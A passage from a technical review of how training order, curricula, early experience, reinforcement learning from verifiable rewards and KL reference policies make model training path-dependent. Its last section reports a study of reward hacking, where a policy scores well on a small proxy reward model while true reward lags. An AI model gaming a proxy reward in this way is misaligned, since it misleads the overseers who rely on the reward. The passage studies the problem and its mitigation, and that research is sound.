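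Chen ran the fully blocked order in two stages, each with its own decay, so the learning rate went back up when B began, which might have raised B's share. A control with a single decay gave $S$ = 0.509, but total accuracy fell from 0.51 to 0.44, and Chen discarded the comparison because the models had not learned equally well. In another control, restarting the decay halfway through an unchanged order of 27-step blocks moved $S$ from 0.407 to 0.291, away from B. Chen concludes that the restart doesn't explain the high share of B in the blocked order. This is less convincing than a single-decay control with equal accuracy would have been, because B didn't fill the whole second stage in the 27-step order, as it did in the blocked one.

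### The convention changes and the accuracy does not

The order strongly affected which convention the models used but had little effect on how many problems they could solve. With decay, total accuracy was 0.528 for the fully mixed order and 0.513 for A then B. Across twelve training set-ups, including models trained on only one half, total accuracy varied by 9.7% of its average, while $S$ ranged from 0.04 to 0.87.

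A benchmark that accepted only convention B would have scored the mixed model at 22% and the blocked model at 45%, and a reader might have concluded that blocked training had doubled the model's ability. Chen looked at 386 cases in which both kinds of model solved the problem. The preferred convention changed in 48% of them, 179 times from A to B and 7 times from B to A.

Since a new problem contains no sign of which convention applies, the best a model can do is use each one as often as it appeared in training. The mixed models did roughly this, often answering the same problem under different conventions in different samples. Chen then varied the proportions in a second corpus, which began with half its answers as numerals and half spelled out, both correct. When numerals rose to two thirds of the data, the share of spelled-out answers in the output fell from 0.453 to 0.312, close to the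 predicted 0.500 and 0.333.

In that corpus, Chen also added a marker to each prompt to show which convention to use. The gap between blocked and mixed training then fell from 9.9 percentage points to 0.1. Without the marker, the data had not specified which convention to use, and the order of training affected the result. Similarly, chance affected how far McCoy and colleagues' BERT models relied on a shortcut that their training examples did little to discourage.

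Chen repeated some of the experiments with a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base. Full blocking again had a strong effect, and the marker again nearly removed the gap between blocked and mixed training. But two predictions failed. One was that the less blocked orders would differ by no more than 0.038 under decay, and they differed by 0.054. The first model's difference, 0.042, was also above that limit, so the limit was badly chosen.

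The other failed prediction concerned which half came last. When Chen made the first model's 54-step blocks end on A instead of B, accuracy under A rose by 8.5 points and accuracy under B fell by 8.8. In the second model, accuracy rose by 2.0 points under A and 0.1 under B. Chen suggests that blocks of this length had barely affected the second model, so there was little to reverse. This explanation is reasonable, but Chen offered it only after seeing the result.

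The comparison of constant and decaying rates used only the first model and one artificial conflict, the corpus with shifted answers. But Chen cites a similar finding from pretraining by Luo and colleagues, that a curriculum's advantage at a constant rate shrank under decay. If the finding holds generally, reports of order effects should state the learning-rate schedule, because a constant rate makes such effects easier to find.

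### Early data that impair later learning

In pretraining, different kinds of data often arrive in separate phases, and the early phases may affect how well a model learns from the later ones. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, call this primacy bias, a term also used in reinforcement learning for the lasting influence of early experience. They train one model on the target data first and another on different data first, then give both the same second phase. Primacy sensitivity is the gap that remains after long training:

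$$\Delta_{\mathrm{prim}}(N) = \lim_{t\to\infty}\big[\,\ell(\theta_{\mathrm{other}}(t)) - \ell(\theta_{\mathrm{target}}(t))\,\big]$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $\ell$ is the error or loss on the target data, and the subscripts show which data came first. A positive value means starting with the other data left the model worse at the target task. In practice, Harwani and Zheng stop training when performance on the target appears to have converged.

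The first experiment used simple fully connected networks that classify small images. For 30,000 updates, one network trained on correctly labelled images and the other on images with random labels. Both then trained for another 120,000 updates, three quarters of them on correct labels and the rest on a new set of random labels. Narrow networks that had started with random labels ended with clearly higher error than those that had started with correct labels. The gap shrank almost to zero as the networks became wider.

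The damage to the narrow networks persisted even though they had largely forgotten the original random labels by the end. Harwani and Zheng also compared the neurons most active on the random-label images after the first phase with those most active on the target images at the end, and found that the overlap generally fell as width increased. They suggest that a wide network can learn the new task with fresh neurons, while a narrow one has to reuse neurons that the early data already shaped. The overlap fits this explanation but doesn't show that reusing neurons causes the damage.

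Harwani and Zheng then pretrained language models with 100 million, 500 million and one billion parameters. In the first half of training, each model trained on either English or an alternative (code, mathematics, German or Finnish). In the second half, every model trained on a mix of 75% English and 25% of the alternative. At all three sizes, the models that began with English ended with lower loss on English.

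These results don't contradict the finding that width protects a network, because Harwani and Zheng gave the larger language models more data, whereas the image networks all trained on the same task. The results also don't show that a much larger language model would be immune, since the evidence that size removes primacy sensitivity comes from the image networks.

The two groups of language models also trained on different amounts of English. English made up 87.5% of training for models that started with it (all of the first half and three quarters of the second) and 37.5% for the others. At one billion parameters, the first group trained on English for 75,250 steps and the second for 32,250, a 2.3-fold difference. Harwani and Zheng considered each phase largely sufficient for convergence, but the largest models trained on only about 1.4 billion bytes in total, which is little for their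 size. If their English loss was still falling, the extra English would explain at least part of the gap.

The image networks had a smaller imbalance, 120,000 target updates against 90,000. The wide networks had almost no gap despite the same imbalance, so unequal exposure is a less likely explanation for the gap in the narrow networks. However, narrow networks may need more updates.

The language-model experiment is evidence that training history matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of order. The second half of training was identical for both groups, yet a gap between them remained, so the outcome of that half depended on the checkpoint it started from. We can't tell whether training on the same total amounts of English and code in two different orders would also have left a gap.

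The same problem affects Harwani and Zheng's proposed remedy, which replaces 30% of updates throughout training with a sample of the English data. This lowered English loss in every condition they tested with the one-billion-parameter models. But it also raised the proportion of English from 37.5% to about 56%, so the models could have improved because they saw English earlier, because they saw more of it, or both.

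### The same examples at different times

To isolate the effect of order, an experiment has to use each kind of example equally often in every arm. *Curriculum Learning as Transport* compared curricula this way on 12 synthetic tasks, with 33 ways of varying difficulty and three training budgets, for a total of 99 conditions. In 92 of those conditions, the easy-to-hard curriculum beat its exact reverse on the task's hardest level. A constant mixture with the same total exposure had a similar overall average, but did better on easy examples and worse on hard ones.

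Most of these models were small transformers trained from scratch, and all used a constant learning rate. An easy-to-hard run also ends with mostly hard examples, so some of its advantage on them may come from recency, just as the one-weight model ends closer to B's best value because B came last.

Other experiments in *Curriculum Learning as Transport* suggest that recency isn't the whole explanation. Some models trained on one level and then a harder one, while others trained only on the harder level. Both groups spent the same number of steps on the harder level, but the models with earlier training started it ahead and learned it faster. Recency can't explain the difference because both groups ended on the same level, though the models with earlier training also had more training in total.

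Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for recency directly in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*. People and small neural networks learned to sort eight cartoon bugs into good and bad. Six of the bugs followed a rule about a single feature, such as wing shape, and two were exceptions. Over five blocks of 48 trials, the proportion of exceptions rose from zero to a half in one curriculum, fell from a half to zero in another, and stayed at a quarter in a third. Every bug appeared equally often in all three curricula.

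Of the people who saw exceptions late, 65% had learned both the rule and the exceptions by the final test, compared with 44% of those who saw a constant proportion of exceptions and 19% of those who saw them early. Rubruck and colleagues also trained a separate network on each participant's exact sequence of trials, and the three curricula ranked in the same order for the networks.

They then retrained the networks with an identical extra block at the end, in which a quarter of the trials were exceptions. Presenting exceptions late had originally raised accuracy on them by 6.3 percentage points compared with a constant proportion, and the extra block reduced this advantage to 4.0 points. It also eliminated the harm from presenting exceptions early and a small loss of accuracy on the rule-following bugs when exceptions came late. Recency therefore explained both harms and about a third of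 the benefit.

The remaining benefit is good evidence that the effect of order alone can outlast the final examples, at least for a while. The extra block was only a fifth as long as the original training, and a longer one might have removed more of the benefit. Rubruck and colleagues added the block only for the networks, so recency may explain more of the difference between the groups of people.

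Earlier learning also affected how much the order mattered. Networks that had first learned a one-feature rule on other bugs gained 5.1 points on exceptions from the late-exceptions curriculum, but those that had first learned a rule combining two features gained only 1.8. Rubruck and colleagues argue that a network that has learned to ignore a feature gets only weak gradients for it, and that a good curriculum helps the network use the feature again. When they froze each network's hidden layer so that its internal representations couldn't change, the two groups gained equally.

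The effect of data order can last through a long period of later training. *What Should Data Teach?* reports on a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters that trained first on 1.2 billion tokens selected from its training data, then in the ordinary way up to 100 billion tokens. A second model had the same total data without the selected start. The first model reached the second's final validation performance after 82 billion tokens. It was still ahead at 100 billion, so nearly 99 billion tokens of ordinary training had not removed the advantage of the early selection.

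### Curricula that made no difference

Many experiments with curricula have found little or no benefit. In *When Do Curricula Work?* (2021), Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur ran thousands of experiments on data order. As LeDoux recounts, they found only marginal benefits when models trained to convergence on clean data. Curricula helped more clearly when training was short or some labels were wrong. LeDoux objects that they shuffled the examples within each stage of the curriculum, which would cancel the consistent effects of a fixed order. This does limit what their result shows, but developers who use a curriculum usually shuffle within stages too.

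*Curriculum Learning as Transport* also reports a more recent null result, from fine-tuning three pretrained language models with one to three billion parameters on science and reasoning questions. A constant mixture of difficulties gave the highest average accuracy for every model and training budget. With the longest training, the largest model scored 67.6% on the constant mixture, against 66.0% and 66.6% on two easy-to-hard curricula. When total exposure was equal, either hard-to-easy training or the constant mixture always did at least as well on hard questions as easy-to-hard training.

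These runs lasted between 16 and 128 updates, with a learning rate of only $5 \times 10^{-6}$. With so few small steps, the models may all have stayed close to the starting checkpoint, whatever the order of their data. The result is relevant to short fine-tuning runs of this kind, but provides little evidence about longer training or training with larger updates.

Pretraining may also reduce the effect of a curriculum. *Curriculum Learning as Transport* tested this by pretraining a small model on a mixture of its synthetic tasks before applying the curricula. As pretraining increased, the advantage of easy-to-hard over hard-to-easy training fell from 13.5 percentage points to 2.3, and its advantage over the exposure-matched mixture fell from 3.9 to 0.2. The models also approached perfect scores on the easier levels, so part of the narrowing may come from a lack of room to improve. A procedure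 could therefore be nearly path-independent over curricula from one starting checkpoint and clearly path-dependent from another.

All of these null results concern accuracy. Chen's experiment would also have looked like a null result if judged by total accuracy, even though reversing the two halves of the data changed the convention used in most of the correct answers. For its fine-tuning results, *Curriculum Learning as Transport* reports accuracy at each difficulty level, but not how often models trained in different orders gave the same answer to the same question.

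## How reinforcement learning makes early choices last

In the experiments on data order, researchers decided which examples a model saw and when. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates much of its own training data, so a small early difference between two runs can affect everything they train on afterwards.

### The loop between policy and data

Suppose a language model can solve a certain kind of equation by algebra or by trial and error. Algebra works more often, but the model uses it only 1% of the time. RLVR then trains the model on answers it samples itself.

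If the model uses algebra in 1% of its answers and training samples eight answers per problem, none of the eight will use algebra $0.99^8$, or 92%, of the time. In those cases the scores contain no information about how well algebra works, and training reinforces whichever trial-and-error answers happened to be right. Because the model rarely uses algebra, training has few chances to make it use algebra more often.

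Pretraining and SFT have no such loop. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) traces a common problem in reinforcement learning to this loop. Learning can get stuck on one plateau after another, and the agent learns one thing at a time even when learning several at once would be better.

### A slow start with two actions

With only two actions, we can calculate how much a low starting probability slows learning. Let $p$ be the probability of the better action and $\Delta$ the difference between the two rewards. The softmax function turns the policy's scores for the actions, called logits, into probabilities. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the rate at which each logit changes as the action's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average reward.

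The better action's reward is $(1-p)\Delta$ above the average, so its logit rises at a rate of $p(1-p)\Delta$. The worse action's logit falls at the same rate. The difference between the logits is the log-odds of the better action, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 2p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

Time $t$ here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With $\Delta = 1$, the log-odds grow at a rate of 0.5 when $p = 0.5$ but only 0.0198 when $p = 0.01$, about 25 times more slowly. Under SFT on examples of the better action, the log-odds would instead grow at $2(1-p)$, which is 1 at $p = 0.5$ and 1.98 at $p = 0.01$, so SFT raises the log-odds of a rare action faster than those of a common one.

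Solving the equation gives the probability of the better action over time.

| Training time | Start at $p = 0.5$ | Start at $p = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 60 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.988 |

If training stops at time 20, the two policies are almost opposites, but by time 100 they are nearly the same. As training time goes to infinity, both converge to always choosing the better action. Training is therefore path-independent over these two starts if it runs for long enough, but path-dependent if it stops at 20. A policy that starts with a 0.001 probability of choosing the better action would need about 506 units of time to reach even odds, compared with 54 for one that starts at 0.01.

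Mei and colleagues proved that this kind of training approaches the best possible reward from any start, for any number of actions, but its speed depends on the best action's lowest probability during training. In one of their examples, three actions give rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that starts with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 for these actions gets close to the optimum within about 100 steps, but one that starts with 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94 takes more than 7,000. From the second start, the logit of the second-best action at first rises over four times as fast as that of the best. Once the policy mostly chooses the second-best action, it rarely samples the best one, and switching would raise the reward by only 0.1.

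These calculations use exact average gradients, whereas real training estimates them from sampled actions. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, proved that sampling doesn't change the limit in this simple setting. Even with a constant learning rate, the policy tries every action infinitely often and almost surely converges on the best one. But in both proofs, every action has its own logit. In a language model, all answers share the same weights, so training on one problem can make a rare answer to another problem more or less likely, and the waiting times could be much shorter or longer than the formula gives.

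### When two outcomes are equally good

The proof for sampled actions also assumes that no two actions have the same average reward. Such ties are very common in RLVR, because every correct answer to a problem usually earns the same reward.

Suppose a policy gives 40% probability to one correct answer, 10% to another and 50% to a wrong answer. Both correct answers beat the average reward by the same amount, but the logit of the first rises four times as fast because the policy produces it four times as often. By the time the policy is right 99% of the time, the first answer has a probability of about 96% and the second about 3%. In the limit, the policy gives only the first answer, though it would give only the second if their starting probabilities were swapped. Both policies earn the maximum reward, so the reward alone doesn't show that the starting probabilities determined the answer.

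Ties matter more when agents have to coordinate. Let two players each choose A or B, and pay both of them 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. In self-play, an agent trains by playing with copies of itself. If each copy chooses A with probability $p$, then A earns $p$ on average and B earns $1-p$, so the reward gap is $2p - 1$ and

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 2p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

If $p$ starts above one half, it rises to 1, and if it starts below one half, it falls to 0. The starting value permanently determines the convention, just as the starting point determines the valley in the two-valley model. More exploration doesn't easily help. Trying the neglected action was informative in the earlier example, but here a player who tries B while the other keeps to A earns nothing, which only confirms the existing convention.

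If ten runs begin from one checkpoint with $p = 0.6$, they will all settle on A, and the procedure will look path-robust. If the checkpoint had $p = 0.4$, they would all settle on B. If the runs begin from random weights that put $p$ slightly above or below one half, some will settle on A and others on B, but every run will still earn the maximum reward with its own copies.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, so they depend on hints and on conventions about what the hints mean. The researchers trained twelve agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three seeds. They compared the agents' self-play scores with their cross-play scores, which agents earn with partners from other runs of the same method.

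| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD, a standard self-play method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores were nearly identical, but the SAD agents could hardly play with one another. One agent used a hint about a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play shuffles the names of the colours separately for each player during training, so a convention that depends on a particular colour stops working.

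The score of 2.52 reflects differences in network design as well as chance. Hu and colleagues also tested a published self-play agent with partners that differed from it only in seed, and it scored 20.99 with these partners and 23.99 with itself. The researchers had picked this agent for its good cross-play, so a typical agent would probably have lost more. The comparison still suggests that varying only the seed can greatly understate how far independently built agents diverge.

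People had trouble with self-play conventions too. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 9.15 points with the published self-play agent and 15.75 with an Other-Play agent. But Other-Play only partly solved the problem. In three-player Hanabi, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 in self-play and 17.36 with partners from other runs, according to *Off-Belief Learning* (2021).

In another cooperative game, Yokai, agents' scores with partners from other seeds were a good guide to their scores with partners from other implementations. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, trained Other-Play agents with 22 implementations that differed in features such as learning-rate schedule, weight initialisation and number of layers. They kept the eleven whose agents played competently, with eight seeds each. Agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from other seeds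 of the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from other implementations.

This result counts against assuming that every training choice matters. But Other-Play was designed to remove arbitrary conventions, so it is a favourable case. Wolski and colleagues also tested only one game and one underlying algorithm, and they varied implementation details rather than the curriculum or the starting policy. In the two-player game above, the starting policy decides the outcome.

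### Primacy bias and resets

An agent's early experience can also harm later learning by changing its weights, even if the later data are good. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) defined primacy bias as a tendency to overfit initial experiences in a way that damages later learning. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, using an algorithm that stores its experience in a replay buffer and trains on it repeatedly. They updated one agent 100,000 times on its first 100 data points, then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after collecting almost a million new data points.

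The agent's poor performance might have come from poor data, since a robot that can't run collects little experience of running. One experiment tested this by giving a fresh network the replay buffer of an agent that had failed because of too many updates per step. The fresh network learned quickly and approached the best possible performance. The failed agent had therefore collected good enough data but had lost the ability to learn from it.

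As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset some or all of the network's layers to random values while keeping the replay buffer. Scores dropped after each reset but soon recovered, often to a higher level. On a set of simulated control tasks, resets raised the average score over the middle half of the results from 501 to 656 for one algorithm and from 569 to 762 for another. Performance suffered badly when they also emptied the buffer at each reset.

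The benefit of resets depends on the task. In a task with a simulated cheetah, ordinary training already succeeded and resets made no major difference. *Fisher-Guided Selective Forgetting* (Falzari and Sabatelli, 2025) also found signs of primacy bias in the four-legged robot but not in a swimming one. The four-legged robot's final score was about 650 without a remedy, 780 with resets and 850 with a method that adds scaled noise to the weights. The swimmer scored about 350 in all three cases.

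Similar damage can occur in language models. In *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) updated a three-billion-parameter model 200 times on one small batch, then continued with ordinary preference tuning. The model's mathematical performance still had not recovered after training on all the remaining data. Their remedy periodically mixes the current weights with the original ones. This extreme test doesn't show that ordinary RLVR causes the same damage, because most RLVR reuses a batch far less often and trains on recent answers.

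### Pretraining as the early experience

For a language model in RLVR, pretraining is the early experience, and it determines which answers the model samples at first. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only to solve familiar ones more reliably. They measured Pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is

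$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Pass@1 is therefore ordinary accuracy, and Pass@k with a large $k$ measures coverage, the range of problems that the model can solve at all.

Average accuracy and Pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 30% to 90% but lowers it on another from 2% to 0.1%. Average accuracy rises from 16% to 45%, while average Pass@256 falls from almost 100% to about 61%.

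Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. During one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while Pass@256 fell. With 32-billion-parameter models, the base model solved about 9% more of one mathematics benchmark than the RLVR model when each had 128 attempts. The researchers also read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest solvable problems in another benchmark and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success.

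Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what current RLVR can achieve. In support, they showed that the base model gave high probability to the RLVR model's answers, though they checked only two problems. They also compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms and found only slight differences. But the runs being compared shared a base model, the factor they thought mattered most.

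By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's answers expanded its coverage. The two-action calculation suggests that this is because supervised learning can quickly raise the probability of an answer the model almost never produces, while reinforcement learning can't reward that answer until the model produces it.

### Skewed pretraining in a small network

It is hard to pretrain a large language model in several ways to compare the effects on RLVR, so Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They pretrained it on data skewed so that the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest, then trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for the right digit and 0 otherwise. They compared it with a network that started reinforcement learning from random weights.

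Coverage shrank in the pretrained network but not in the randomly initialised one. Training mostly on rare digits improved the pretrained network's coverage at first, but coverage later declined as the network forgot the common digits. After more heavily skewed pretraining, the network needed more steps to master the rare digits and changed fewer of its weights.

Coverage is an odd measure for a task with only ten possible answers. A network that guesses at random will find the right digit within 32 attempts 97% of the time, so a random start has high coverage without any skill. The pretrained network might have lost coverage partly because it stopped guessing at random. The delay in learning rare digits is more convincing evidence that the start matters.

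Nguyen and colleagues argue that large models also stay close to their start. If training changes the weights only slightly, a linear approximation should predict the final model's outputs:

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ denotes the starting weights and $\theta$ the final ones. The gradient comes entirely from the starting model, so a run in this near-linear regime mostly reuses features the model already had. The KL divergence between the real policy and the approximation was 0.04 to 0.13 in four publicly available models trained by reinforcement learning, compared with 12.7 and 17.9 in two models trained by SFT.

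The gap is very large, but the comparison doesn't isolate the training method. The models had different starting points and training data, and any method looks nearly linear if it moves the weights only a little. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), a separate study of arithmetic, supports the general picture, finding that RLVR improved behaviour by changing the distribution of final outputs rather than the model's internal representations of reasoning errors.

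### Harder problems and longer training

If RLVR keeps a model close to its starting point, the choice of training problems might determine how far it can move. Nguyen and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model for 512 steps each on easy problems, hard problems, or the full set. The table gives Pass@128 on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
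|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| Full set | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training on hard problems preserved coverage much better than training on easy ones. It is less clear whether it also expanded coverage, because each setting had only one run and the gain on MATH-500 was a single problem. With a Llama model of similar size, training only on hard problems again gave higher coverage than training on the full set, but coverage fell below the starting model's on two of the three benchmarks.

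When Nguyen and colleagues extended the hard-only training to 2,048 steps, the Qwen model solved more and more of the problems that the starting model could not solve. It also lost the ability to solve problems that the starting model could, so total coverage fell. The total alone does not show these separate gains and losses.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use a similar observation to challenge the claim that RLVR can't go beyond the base model. A problem that a model solves once in eight attempts already has a Pass@256 of practically 100%. More training on it can't expand coverage, but can still concentrate probability on a few answers, as in the example with two correct answers. In their runs, a seven-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth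 and twentieth pass through the data, while its Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They also tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, and found that standard RLVR made some of them solvable. Some of these gains may be luck, because a base model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will still fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. But when Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no correct answer among eight samples, Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Luck in which problems were selected doesn't readily explain this result.

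*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that standard RLVR has no successful reasoning to reinforce when none of the model's answers to a problem are correct, and proposes a curriculum to get past this limit. Methods that compare each answer with the group's average also get no signal if every answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues instead lower the probability of each wrong answer, which leaves more probability for answers the model hasn't sampled. The model can eventually find a correct answer this way, although the update doesn't specifically favour it.

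The two sides of the dispute disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Yue and colleagues measured the net change in coverage under common training recipes and left open whether more training could surpass the base model. Chen and colleagues changed the recipe and measured gains and losses separately. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes a rule consistent with both results, which is that RLVR helps when the model's most common answer is correct and harms when a correct answer is present but less common. The two-action formula can't explain this harm because it always favours the better answer. Real training differs from the formula because it relies on a few samples and uses the same weights for every problem.

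Some researchers think RLVR runs have been too short. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that coverage can shrink at first and expand later, and cites a complaint that many studies stop after a few hundred steps. But Nguyen and colleagues' longer run lost coverage overall, and *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that simply extending one run caused a sudden drop in programming scores. The developers restored progress by resetting the optimiser's state and the reference policy.

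Resets, harder problems and longer training can keep a model's early history from limiting it permanently. The history may still matter, though, because a remedy can help two models without making them alike. The RLVR studies mostly measured how many problems a model could solve. To find out whether a remedy makes training path-independent, researchers would have to apply it to models with different starting checkpoints and compare the final policies.

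## Reference policies, starting checkpoints and the order of training stages

An earlier stage of training can affect a later one by supplying its reference policy, its starting weights or both. The reference policy's effect is easier to calculate, because the loss includes a KL penalty for diverging from that policy.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Suppose a model can give several answers to a prompt, and answer $y$ earns the reward $r(y)$. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the aim of training is to maximise

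$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

To find the maximum, define the policy

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. If we put this into $J$, the reference policy cancels, which leaves

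$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The sum is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. $J$ therefore has exactly one maximum, at $\pi^*$. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the same solution, with $\gamma$ in place of $1/\beta$.

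With only two answers, A and B, the formula becomes

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \times \exp\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}\right)$$

The table shows how often the best policy gives answer A, starting from two different reference policies.

| Reference gives A | Equal rewards | A ahead by 1, $\beta = 0.5$ | A ahead by 1, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
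| 90% | 90% | 98.5% | over 99.99% |
| 10% | 10% | 45.1% | 99.96% |

If the rewards are equal, the exponential factor is 1 and the shares never change. If A's reward is higher by 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4. Odds of 9 to 1 in favor of A become 66.5 to 1, and odds of 1 to 9 become 0.82 to 1, so the second policy still gives the worse answer more than half the time.

Since the maximum is unique, every seed that reaches it ends in the same policy. A developer with the second reference policy could run training ten times, get A in 45% of answers each time, and never learn that another reference would have led to 98.5%. This counts as path dependence only if the reference policy counts as part of the path.

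A weaker penalty makes the two policies behave more alike, but for any positive $\beta$, their log-odds of A at the optimum still differ by 4.39, as they do between the two references. With $\beta = 0.1$, both policies almost always give A, so their answers hardly differ. When the rewards are equal, their answers differ as much as the references' do, however small $\beta$ is.

In the earlier RLVR example with two equally rewarded correct answers, unpenalised training widened the ratio between them from 4 to 1 to about 32 to 1. Under a KL penalty, the best policy keeps the ratio at 4 to 1. The starting policy determines the result in both cases.

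The formula also shows how hard it is to recover an answer that the reference policy almost never gives. If the reference gives the better answer once in a million times, the best policy with $\beta = 0.5$ gives it about seven times in a million. To reach even odds, the developer would have to lower $\beta$ to about 0.07.

*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) argues that a common order of stages creates this problem. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and the small model tends to lose rare behaviours. If the developer then uses the small model as the reference for preference tuning, that reference may give almost no probability to some behaviours that people want. Cha and Cho recommend preference tuning before distillation.

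One experiment compared tuning before distillation with tuning after it, using artificial data with eight clusters. The original reference policy covered six clusters, and the distilled versions covered three or four. The goal of tuning was to produce points from one chosen cluster, which distillation had dropped. A second experiment compared the two orders on small language models from the SmolLM2 family. In both experiments, distilling first gave worse results on the target behaviour. But tuning before distillation also means tuning the original model instead of the compact one, so the language-model result may be partly due to a more capable model and not only to a better reference.

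A developer could also use several reference policies at once. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* proves that the best policy has the same form as with one reference, except that a weighted geometric mean of the references replaces the single reference. If two references put 90% and 10% on answer A and have equal weight, their mean puts 50% on A. With a reward gap of 1 in favor of A and $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy puts 88% on A. The result still depends on the choice of references and weights. An answer also stays rare if just one reference almost excludes it. For example, if two equally weighted references give an answer probabilities of 50% and one in a million, their mean gives it only about 0.1%.

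### Resetting the reference

Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current policy and then continue training. If each round of training reaches its optimum, the policy after round $k$ is

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{k-1}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta} \propto \dots \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original reference. The last expression is also the optimum of a single round with penalty strength $\beta/k$. For instance, five rounds with $\beta = 0.5$ are equivalent to one with $\beta = 0.1$, which takes the policy that started with 10% on answer A to 99.96%. With equal rewards, no number of resets changes the original shares.

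In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested whether this equivalence holds in practice. They trained language models to summarise online posts, using rewards from a small reward model. A larger reward model had produced the small one's training labels, so the larger model's scores could serve as the true reward. They compared a run with $\beta = 0.06$ and a fixed reference to one with $\beta = 0.3$ and a reference that was reset every 200 steps. According to the formula, the two runs should match after five rounds.

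By step 1,200, the two runs had similar scores from the small reward model, as the formula predicts. But the true reward was significantly higher with resets, and no fixed value of $\beta$ matched it. Ackermann and colleagues also tried keeping the original reference and lowering the penalty to $\beta/i$ in round $i$, which has the same optimum as resetting in every round. This worked better than a fixed penalty but not as well as resets.

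They suggest that resets lead training to regions where the small reward model is more accurate. Late in each round, after the reward had levelled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model's error on the current policy fell. The next round started from this region, and its penalty kept the policy nearby. A weaker penalty towards the original reference doesn't keep the policy near this region.

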